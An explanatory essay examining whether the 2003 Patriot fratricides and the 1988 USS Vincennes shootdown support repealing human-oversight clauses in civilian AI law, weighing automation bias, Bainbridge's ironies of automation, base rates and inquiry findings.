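# Military automation disasters as evidence against human-oversight requirements in civilian AI law

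## What is the argument against human-oversight clauses?

A human-oversight clause is a legal rule that requires a person to take part in, supervise or review the decisions of an automated system. Legislators write such rules for software that scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates or flags benefit claims, hoping that a person will catch its mistakes. Critics argue that the person usually will not, because someone formally in charge of a machine tends to approve what it produces, and that a legal duty of human review therefore protects nobody.

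The critics often cite evidence from military air defence, especially two episodes. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, the US Army's land-based air and missile defence system, shot down friendly aircraft. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) opens with the airliner. According to Jones, the ship's automated radar system first identified the plane as an enemy, and nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for a think tank at Georgetown University, instead treats Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes carried, as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm.

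Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. In the accidents, a person had formal authority over the weapon.
2. That person endorsed a machine error or failed to stop it.
3. The cause was automation bias, a general human tendency to over-rely on automated systems.
4. Civilian reviewers, such as a benefits officer or a credit analyst, are in a relevantly similar position.
5. Human-oversight clauses ask for little more than such a reviewer.

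The conclusion is that the clauses give little protection, and may do harm by making a system look safe.

Accident inquiries can largely settle who had authority over the weapon and what that person did with it, but it is harder to establish why. A crew may follow a wrong output because people in general defer to machines, because their superiors trained them to defer to this one, or because nothing on the screen gave them a reason to doubt it. Only a general human tendency would also affect reviewers in a bank or welfare office however the work was organised. If training or display design was to blame, the natural lesson is to regulate training and display design, and an oversight clause could do that.

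Premise 5, the premise about the law, depends on which law is meant, and two European provisions matter most. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with serious effects on a person that are "based solely on automated processing". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the body that develops it and places it on the market) to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of how people take part in running AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that a perfunctory reviewer could satisfy the wording of Article 22, whereas Article 14 calls for someone who is effective in the role. If they are right, premise 5 fits the GDPR much better than it fits the AI Act.

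### The basic concepts

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output, even against contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues illustrate it with the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Those who used the system's figures trusted them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. The same brief also quotes a researcher who blames the scandal on a gross failure of management, which complicates a purely psychological explanation.

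Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong output, as the Post Office did each time it went to court over a shortfall that did not exist. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. In 2016, in the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver did not step in. He had ignored several alerts about keeping his hands on the wheel, but none had warned him of the trailer.

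Complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works. In the weeks before that crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried Autopilot and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In the same message, he praised the system's performance. Complacency tends to develop this way because users have less reason to watch the road when the system performs well.

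Two more terms describe the person's role in the process. With a human in the loop, a person must take part in each decision before it takes effect. A judge may receive a software-generated score for the risk that an offender will reoffend, but the judge must still pass the sentence. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a safety operator follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Both examples come from Baum and Laux, who compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. A small design change can turn one into the other. Software that waits for approval has a human in the loop, but if it goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within a short time, it has a human on the loop.

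Neither arrangement guarantees that the person does anything useful. In nominal review, a person has formal authority to reject the machine's output but lacks the time, information, skill or incentive to do so. For example, someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without exercising any judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Much of the theory behind the critics' case comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to the operators of process plants, and to some extent pilots, once automatic control has taken over most of their work. Jones borrowed her title three decades later.

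Her reasoning starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates whatever he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

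Taking over requires skill, and skill fades with disuse. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Inexperienced operators make a process swing back and forth around the target, whereas experienced ones move it there smoothly with a minimum of actions. Yet an operator takes over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which calls for more skill than average.

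Knowledge decays in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator also needs time to work out what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 or 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to step in at once must act on minimal information.

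Operators' attention also declines. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies, going back to Mackworth in 1950, that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers may order the operator to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

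Even an alert operator also faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than he does, yet they ask him to check that it is doing the job well. It works faster and takes more factors into account, so he cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed it because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when he and the computer disagree.

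These problems get worse as a system becomes more reliable, because its operators get less practice at handling failures. If it fails only once in five years, they get no practice at all. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. The half-hour limit on vigilance transfers less easily to civilian review, because it concerns a person staring at a display on which almost nothing happens, while a caseworker has a stack of files to work through. The problem of whose verdict should prevail transfers very well. If an agency buys a risk score because it predicts better than its caseworkers, a caseworker who disagrees with the score has to explain why anyone should accept their judgment over it.

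Bainbridge also reported two studies that count against the idea that people uniformly tend to defer to computers. In Sinaiko (1972), operators left most of the work to the computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In Ephrath (1980), performance was worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload.

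She also did not recommend removing the person. She recommended a period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace that an operator can follow. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought a plant should not be built if nobody could supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Time pressure mattered a great deal in her account. Without it, she wrote, people "can be impressive problem solvers". Critics who cite her against a clause that gives reviewers days to decide have to address that statement.

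### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Critics of oversight clauses do not all want the same thing, and the five premises can support two quite different conclusions. The weaker one is that human review alone is not enough. Kahn and colleagues hold a modest version of this view. They write that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors", and they recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interface design and regular review of an organisation's policies. A single accident in which a person with real authority let an error through is enough to show that review is fallible, and a defender of oversight clauses can accept this without changing position.

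Military accidents alone cannot establish the argument's strong conclusion that human-oversight clauses should be repealed. Critics choose these cases because review failed, and they leave out the times an operator stopped an error and no accident followed. Anyone proposing repeal has to show both that people are no better off with the clause than without it and that redrafting it would not help.

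Evidence that human-oversight clauses do active harm would strengthen the argument against them. They might do harm by giving the public false reassurance. Bainbridge's paper listed, among the reasons for keeping people in automated systems, that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. If so, a reviewer who does nothing can still win acceptance for a system that people would otherwise refuse, and a statute that requires a reviewer gives that reassurance official backing. This is plausible, but it remains conjecture until someone compares how readily organisations adopt bad systems with and without such a rule.

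Jones makes the harm claim most directly. From five case studies of legal responses to automation, she concludes that lawmakers who try to protect a value by simply adding or removing a human end up leaving that value less protected or their goal harder to reach. Only two of the cases (robocall regulation and a European right to fair decision-making) involve adding a human, while the other three (railroad safety, warrantless searches and traffic enforcement) involve removing one. Her argument therefore applies equally to laws that simply remove a human and laws that simply add one. She instead calls for better rules, offering seven principles for the design and use of automation, including risk assessment, transparency, and error detection and correction.

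### The military exclusion in the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private company. The Act does apply when a police force uses a military surveillance system for law enforcement, and a provider that markets one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with it. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stages of their talks, and the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw in practice.

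The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the military exclusion. It also left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit how Article 14 and several other articles apply to certain products where existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

The critics' best-known evidence therefore comes from a field that the Act does not regulate, but that does not refute them. In recital 24 of the Act's preamble, the legislators explained that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. Those reasons concern who should make the rules, not whether soldiers and civil servants respond differently to a machine's confident output.

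The exclusion makes the argument depend heavily on premise 4, the claim that civilian reviewers resemble missile crews. A missile crew may have seconds to decide about an aircraft it cannot see. A caseworker may have an afternoon to review one file and make phone calls, or may have four hundred files and a daily quota. The comparison with the crew is much closer in the second case.

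## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

In a Patriot battery, two soldiers sit at radar screens in a truck-mounted compartment. During the first two weeks of the Iraq war, Patriot batteries were involved in three cases of fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own or allied forces. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

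### From radar return to launch

The battery's radar scans the sky, and its computer combines successive returns from one object into a track of its position and movement. The computer then classifies the track. It identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British board of inquiry. The crew see the classification as a symbol on their screen.

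One of those characteristics is silence in response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which the battery sends a signal and equipment on the aircraft replies to identify it as friendly. The two forms of IFF that mattered in 2003 were Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which was encrypted. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment is silent too.

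The engagement mode determines what happens next. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes two modes, drawing on more than 35 years' experience with the system as an Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. A U.S. Army manual lists a separate choice between automatic and manual identification.

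According to Hawley, semi-automatic mode is too slow for ballistic missiles because the engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. But automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which they can influence the computer's reasoning while the rest of the process runs.

A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority normally gives permission to engage, but in 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence without that permission. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Each crew that destroyed an aircraft was responding to what its screen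 showed as an incoming missile.

### The RAF Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence summary puts the missile strike at 2348 on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so sources differ on the date of the loss.

The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared, indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight profile met the computer's criteria for such a missile. Those criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

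The crew interrogated the track and got no reply. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, so the board concluded that the fault lay in the Tornado's IFF, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. It also concluded that the navigator had not disabled the device, by accident or on purpose, although published news accounts blamed the aircrew for not switching it on.

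The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board held that this made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure on the Tornado would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which may be why the codes were missing. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

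The crew had about one minute to decide. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, according to a separate report by US Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, cited by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the classification, so the crew may have had the symbol in view for somewhat longer than a minute. They launched a missile, which killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

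Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training focused on generic threats and covered little about how to spot a false alarm. FlightGlobal reported that this battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

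The case clearly meets the critics' first two premises, that people had authority over the weapon and that they endorsed a machine error. The third premise, that automation bias was the cause, is harder to establish, because this crew had hardly any evidence that the computer was wrong. Their one check, the IFF interrogation, seemed to confirm the classification, but it added no independent evidence because the computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile. Their trainers had told them to trust the system, so the accident cannot show how much they would have trusted it otherwise. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

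### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement carried by AP. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), a news item on a military website, quotes the Washington Post as reporting that the system "prepared to fire". StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody could see the screen or stop a launch. The Defense Science Board's summary does not mention this, and the claim needs better support before anyone relies on it.

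*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft and that pilots feared flying near them. One pilot said of a damaged Patriot radar, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

This incident is weak evidence for the argument against oversight clauses. The battery did not fire, and no public account shows a Patriot operator approving a wrong output. The pilot made the mistaken identification that led to the attack.

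### The Navy F/A-18C

Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before any launch. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18s back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected the track and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was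 real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference affecting the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker in the final approach and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker found White's aircraft instead of a ballistic missile. Hawley also maintains that the officer in charge at the command centre never meant to fire, and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" only to prepare the batteries. They were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot in the heat of the moment, and the first available launcher fired.

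Ding explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, interference between their pulses could produce false ballistic trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, both batteries' reports could have come from the same interference, so the second report was not independent evidence. People who took it as confirmation would have grown more confident without learning anything new.

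*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a Dallas television journalist who had travelled with the battalion, gives the fullest description of the screen. His sources told him that Echo Battery, the unit that fired, saw a highly credible missile symbol unlike any false track it had seen before. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to see the target's speed, which would have helped them tell a missile from an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone had checked. Like Hawley, Riggs reports an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automated launch.

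Riggs's account needs some caution because he had left Echo Battery before the shootdown and does not name his sources. He also describes the Tornado's symbol as a cruise missile in one place and a ballistic missile in another, whereas the British board found that the symbol was for an anti-radiation missile. Better evidence may not exist, since he reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board also acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents.

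Riggs is more reliable on what he saw himself. Before the invasion, in a battalion operations centre in Kuwait, he watched soldiers focus on the symbol of an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. False tracks kept appearing, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. The Army later acknowledged in an internal report that a Patriot unit in Jordan had had the same problem before the war and that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

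His sources also describe two occasions when crews held their fire despite what the system displayed. On the night White died, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, saw the system reclassify the other F/A-18 from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but by then they did not trust the system, and they held their fire.

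If these reports are right, the same battalion both failed and succeeded at catching errors by the same equipment within about a day. Alpha Battery had time to look, and Echo Battery had learned to doubt the display. This counts against the idea that operators simply defer to machines, but two episodes from unnamed sources cannot show how often crews behaved this way.

The shootdown itself does not fit the critics' description neatly either. In Central Command's account, people accepted a false classification and ordered a launch, much as they had with the Tornado. Hawley's account is that nobody decided to fire and that the officer misunderstood what his own order would make the system do. A clearer indication of the engagement mode might have prevented that mistake.

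The official responses were inconsistent too. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Published totals for Patriot's engagements differ. Ding counts 12, including three fratricides (25 percent), while Hawley counts 11, including two fratricides. The Defense Science Board summary supports the lower total, since it records nine engagements of ballistic missiles and two firings at coalition aircraft. Ding's twelfth appears to be the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. So two of 11 engagements, or about 18 percent, hit a friendly aircraft. The number of missiles launched was higher, because crews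 could fire more than one at a target. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, for example, reports four PAC-3s fired at two Iraqi missiles.

The computer must have misread aircraft at a rate far below that 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the task force considered, and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real attack, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false.

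Suppose the system recognises all nine real missiles and misidentifies some fraction *e* of sorties as missiles. The expected number of false alarms is 41,000 × *e*, and the share of genuine alarms is 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *e*). The error rates below are illustrative, since no public source gives the real rate.

| Illustrative error rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
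| 1 sortie in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 sortie in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 sortie in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |

With one error in 10,000 sorties, there would be about four false alarms and nine real attacks. About three in ten missile symbols would then be friendly planes, but a crew told that the system was right about 99.99 percent of aircraft could easily conclude that a missile symbol was almost certainly a missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas, the same error rate would have left more than 99 percent of the alarms genuine, and trusting the symbol would have been much safer with the same equipment.

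The calculation is greatly simplified. One flight could pass several Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The calculation also omits ghost tracks, which appear where there is no aircraft. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If that is roughly correct, something prevented nearly all of them from leading to a launch, and in at least some cases it was a person.

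Either crew may still have been right to fire given what it knew, because a 69 percent chance that a missile is about to hit your position is a strong reason to shoot if you have no time to learn more. But a second check could be valuable. If looking up a target's speed exposed nine out of ten false alarms and never dismissed a real missile, the share of alarms that were false would fall from about three in ten to about one in 23. The check has to add new information, so repeating an IFF interrogation that the computer has already taken into account would achieve little.

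### What the investigators recommended

The British board made 12 recommendations. The ones the Ministry of Defence published mostly concern British equipment and coordination between allies, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer links between airspace planners and the people running operations. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure. The board asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did about Patriot.

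The Defense Science Board task force, which had a wider brief, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. It was much harsher about identification, finding that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and better data sharing between air-defence systems, because a battery could be "very much alone".

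The task force also criticized how people used the Patriot. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended "more operator involvement and control", which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

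The government's own expert task force examined the accidents and called for more human control, which is a problem for anyone who cites Patriot as a reason to drop human-oversight clauses. Critics can fairly answer that the public summary is only a few pages long and includes no test of whether more involvement would have worked. Hawley gives them some support, since his later research on Patriot crews made him doubt that people can reliably supervise such systems. Critics can also point out that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final say. But the task force wanted operators to have tools and training that would let them judge whether the computer was right, rather than just another person to approve launches, and a law that required only a signature would not provide those tools or that training.

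The Air Force had already imposed a cruder kind of human control after the second shootdown. It took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Hawley objects that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so nobody found out how much harm the delay would have done.

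## Did the crew of the USS Vincennes trust the computer too much?

In 2003, the Patriot crews' computer misclassified what it was tracking. On 3 July 1988, however, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly tracked an Iranian airliner climbing away from its airport, yet members of the crew told their captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. This is hard to reconcile with Jones's account, in which the automated system labels the plane an enemy and nobody will challenge it. It also casts some doubt on the explanation given by Kahn and colleagues, who blame a bias against the machine.

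### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Most of the evidence comes from the official inquiry that Rear Admiral William Fogarty led for US Central Command, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what Aegis was tracking and which buttons the operators pressed. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added written endorsements that differed on some important points.

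The US Navy had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the USS Stark that May, American commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June 1988, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also handled civilian flights. Intelligence reports then warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend.

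On the morning of 3 July, the crew of an American frigate saw Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and the Vincennes went to help. A gunboat fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. Two boats later turned towards the American ships, and the Vincennes opened fire at 06:43 UTC. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. During the fight, one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered a full-rudder turn at 30 knots so that the other could fire.

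The table gives the airliner's position from the recorded data, in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time (UTC) | The airliner | The Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Radar detects it just after take-off |
| 06:49–06:50 | About 40 miles away | Crew begin radio warnings on the military and international distress frequencies |
| About 06:50 | Climbing | An operator announces an F-14 |
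| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Rogers tells his commander he intends to fire at 20 miles, and gets permission on condition that he warns the aircraft first |
| 06:52 | About 20 miles away, passing 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles away | Crew begin to report a descent shortly afterwards |
| 06:54:05 | Passing about 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | About 9 miles away | Two missiles launch |
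| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

All 290 people on board died. The pilot had stayed inside his assigned 20-mile-wide air corridor and had not answered the warnings. Crist calculated that Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. Rogers really had under a minute to decide, because he waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away.

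The captain may have created some of that time pressure himself. Crowe held that Iran had started the surface fight and was principally responsible for the accident. But Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters, and notes that other accounts blame Rogers for pursuing the gunboats aggressively. If the crew had stayed out of the gunfight, they would have had more attention for tracking aircraft.

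### Who called it an F-14?

Jones's version is correct only if the computer identified the aircraft. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system measured position, height and speed, and the crew decided what the aircraft was.

The track carried the label "unidentified assumed hostile" from the start. The label apparently followed a standing instruction, since the task force's directives required ships to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crist said he would have that guidance corrected. Neither endorsement explains whether an operator entered the label or a pre-set rule in the computer applied it, and Kahn and colleagues describe Aegis as able to work either way. In both cases, officers had decided beforehand that anything taking off from Iran would count as a possible enemy, so a crew that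 accepted the label was following its commanders' policy.

The more specific claim, that the plane was an F-14, came from the identification supervisor, an enlisted sailor. His console showed a reply in Mode II, a form of IFF that military aircraft use, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using that code. But the airliner was sending only a Mode III code, which civilian flights normally send, though military aircraft can too.

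Fogarty's team could not confirm where the Mode II signal came from. The most likely explanation involves the range gate, a setting that determines the distance from which the IFF equipment accepts replies. The supervisor first set it on the Bandar Abbas area, where the airliner had just taken off. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically, so unless he moved it by hand, the equipment would have kept accepting replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

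Critics of oversight clauses have a fair point here. An operator saw a code on a screen, attached it to the wrong aircraft and announced an F-14, and most of his colleagues accepted the identification. According to Crist, the reading never reappeared, and the ship's main radar system held only the Mode III code. The crew therefore had some reason to doubt the identification but kept it anyway. If automation bias means following equipment too readily, this may be an instance of it.

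It is a weak example of trusting the computer too much, though. The equipment may well have reported a real signal correctly, in which case the mistake was thinking it came from Flight 655. The contrary evidence was also limited, because an attacker could send a Mode III code as a disguise. The supervisor's colleagues heard the identification from him, so they were trusting his interpretation of a reading that most of them had not seen.

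Crowe recorded that one officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, so the claim that nobody objected is also too strong, although nobody else disputed the F-14 label. Rogers also hesitated. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire, because the ship had picked up none of the radar emissions he would have expected from an F-14 and he wanted that confirmation. The information he received over the next two minutes was worse.

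Crowe doubted that the F-14 label mattered much. Without it, he argued, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the standing instruction contributed more to the shootdown than the stray IFF reading.

### The reports of a descent

The range and altitude that Rogers received were correct until about 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer on the air-defence team, began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. According to Crist, the coordinator said it was descending 1,000 feet per mile and speeding up, repeated this in every gap on the ship's internal voice circuit, and was yelling by the end. The display at his own station should have shown a steady climb.

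His reports went to the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. That officer had a correct numerical readout directly in front of him, but he passed the report of a descent on to the captain without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He relied on his colleagues instead of the machine, which is very far from the behaviour that critics of oversight clauses describe.

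Rogers had little chance of catching the mistake himself. The large screens he used for the overall picture could not show altitude in real time, and his was set to show the gunboats. He did not normally read his own numerical display, because he thought the operators were better trained to do it. He had also moved his best air-warfare officer into the advisory post and left that officer's usual job to a less experienced officer. Crist thought this had removed a double check on the information.

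The Navy had an interest in clearing Aegis, an expensive new system, so a finding that the computer was right deserves some suspicion. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis would get the blame. But the finding does not depend on the Vincennes's tapes alone, because the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the frigate USS Sides was also tracking the airliner and saw the same climb.

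The public first heard the crew's version from Crowe, who announced that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor. After Fogarty contradicted him on both points, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted Crowe's initial claims.

It is uncertain how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the reports were unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

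### Four explanations for the false descent

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the witnesses' memories did not match the tapes. The two specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event interpret the evidence to fit it. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, and attacking aircraft often dive. Under stress and fatigue, people may reject data that conflicts with such a belief. Crist found this the most reasonable explanation offered.

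The circumstances make it plausible. The crew had been warned of an attack that weekend, was in a gun battle, and was getting no answer from the aircraft. Three other crew members believed the aircraft was descending, although Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they got the idea from the coordinator's shouting, their accounts add little to his.

The timing is a problem for the scenario fulfillment theory. The F-14 identification came at about 06:50, but the altitude reports stayed accurate for more than three minutes afterwards. If the crew's expectation was strong enough to make them report a climb as a descent, it should perhaps have distorted the reports earlier. Stress may have overwhelmed them only as the aircraft approached firing range, but nobody can test that now. Ding argues that later research has undermined scenario fulfillment and points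 instead to information overload and awkward displays. He lists Roberts and Dotterway's *The Vincennes Incident* (1995) among the strongest critiques.

In another explanation, the computer was more to blame. Each ship gave a new radar contact a track number, and ships shared their tracks over a data link. The Vincennes reportedly first called the airliner 4474, while the Sides called it 4131. When the computer matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to an American jet that was coming in to land on an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. In the Naval History and Heritage Command account, Rogers then asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, and someone correctly replied that 4474, which was now the jet, was descending at 450 knots.

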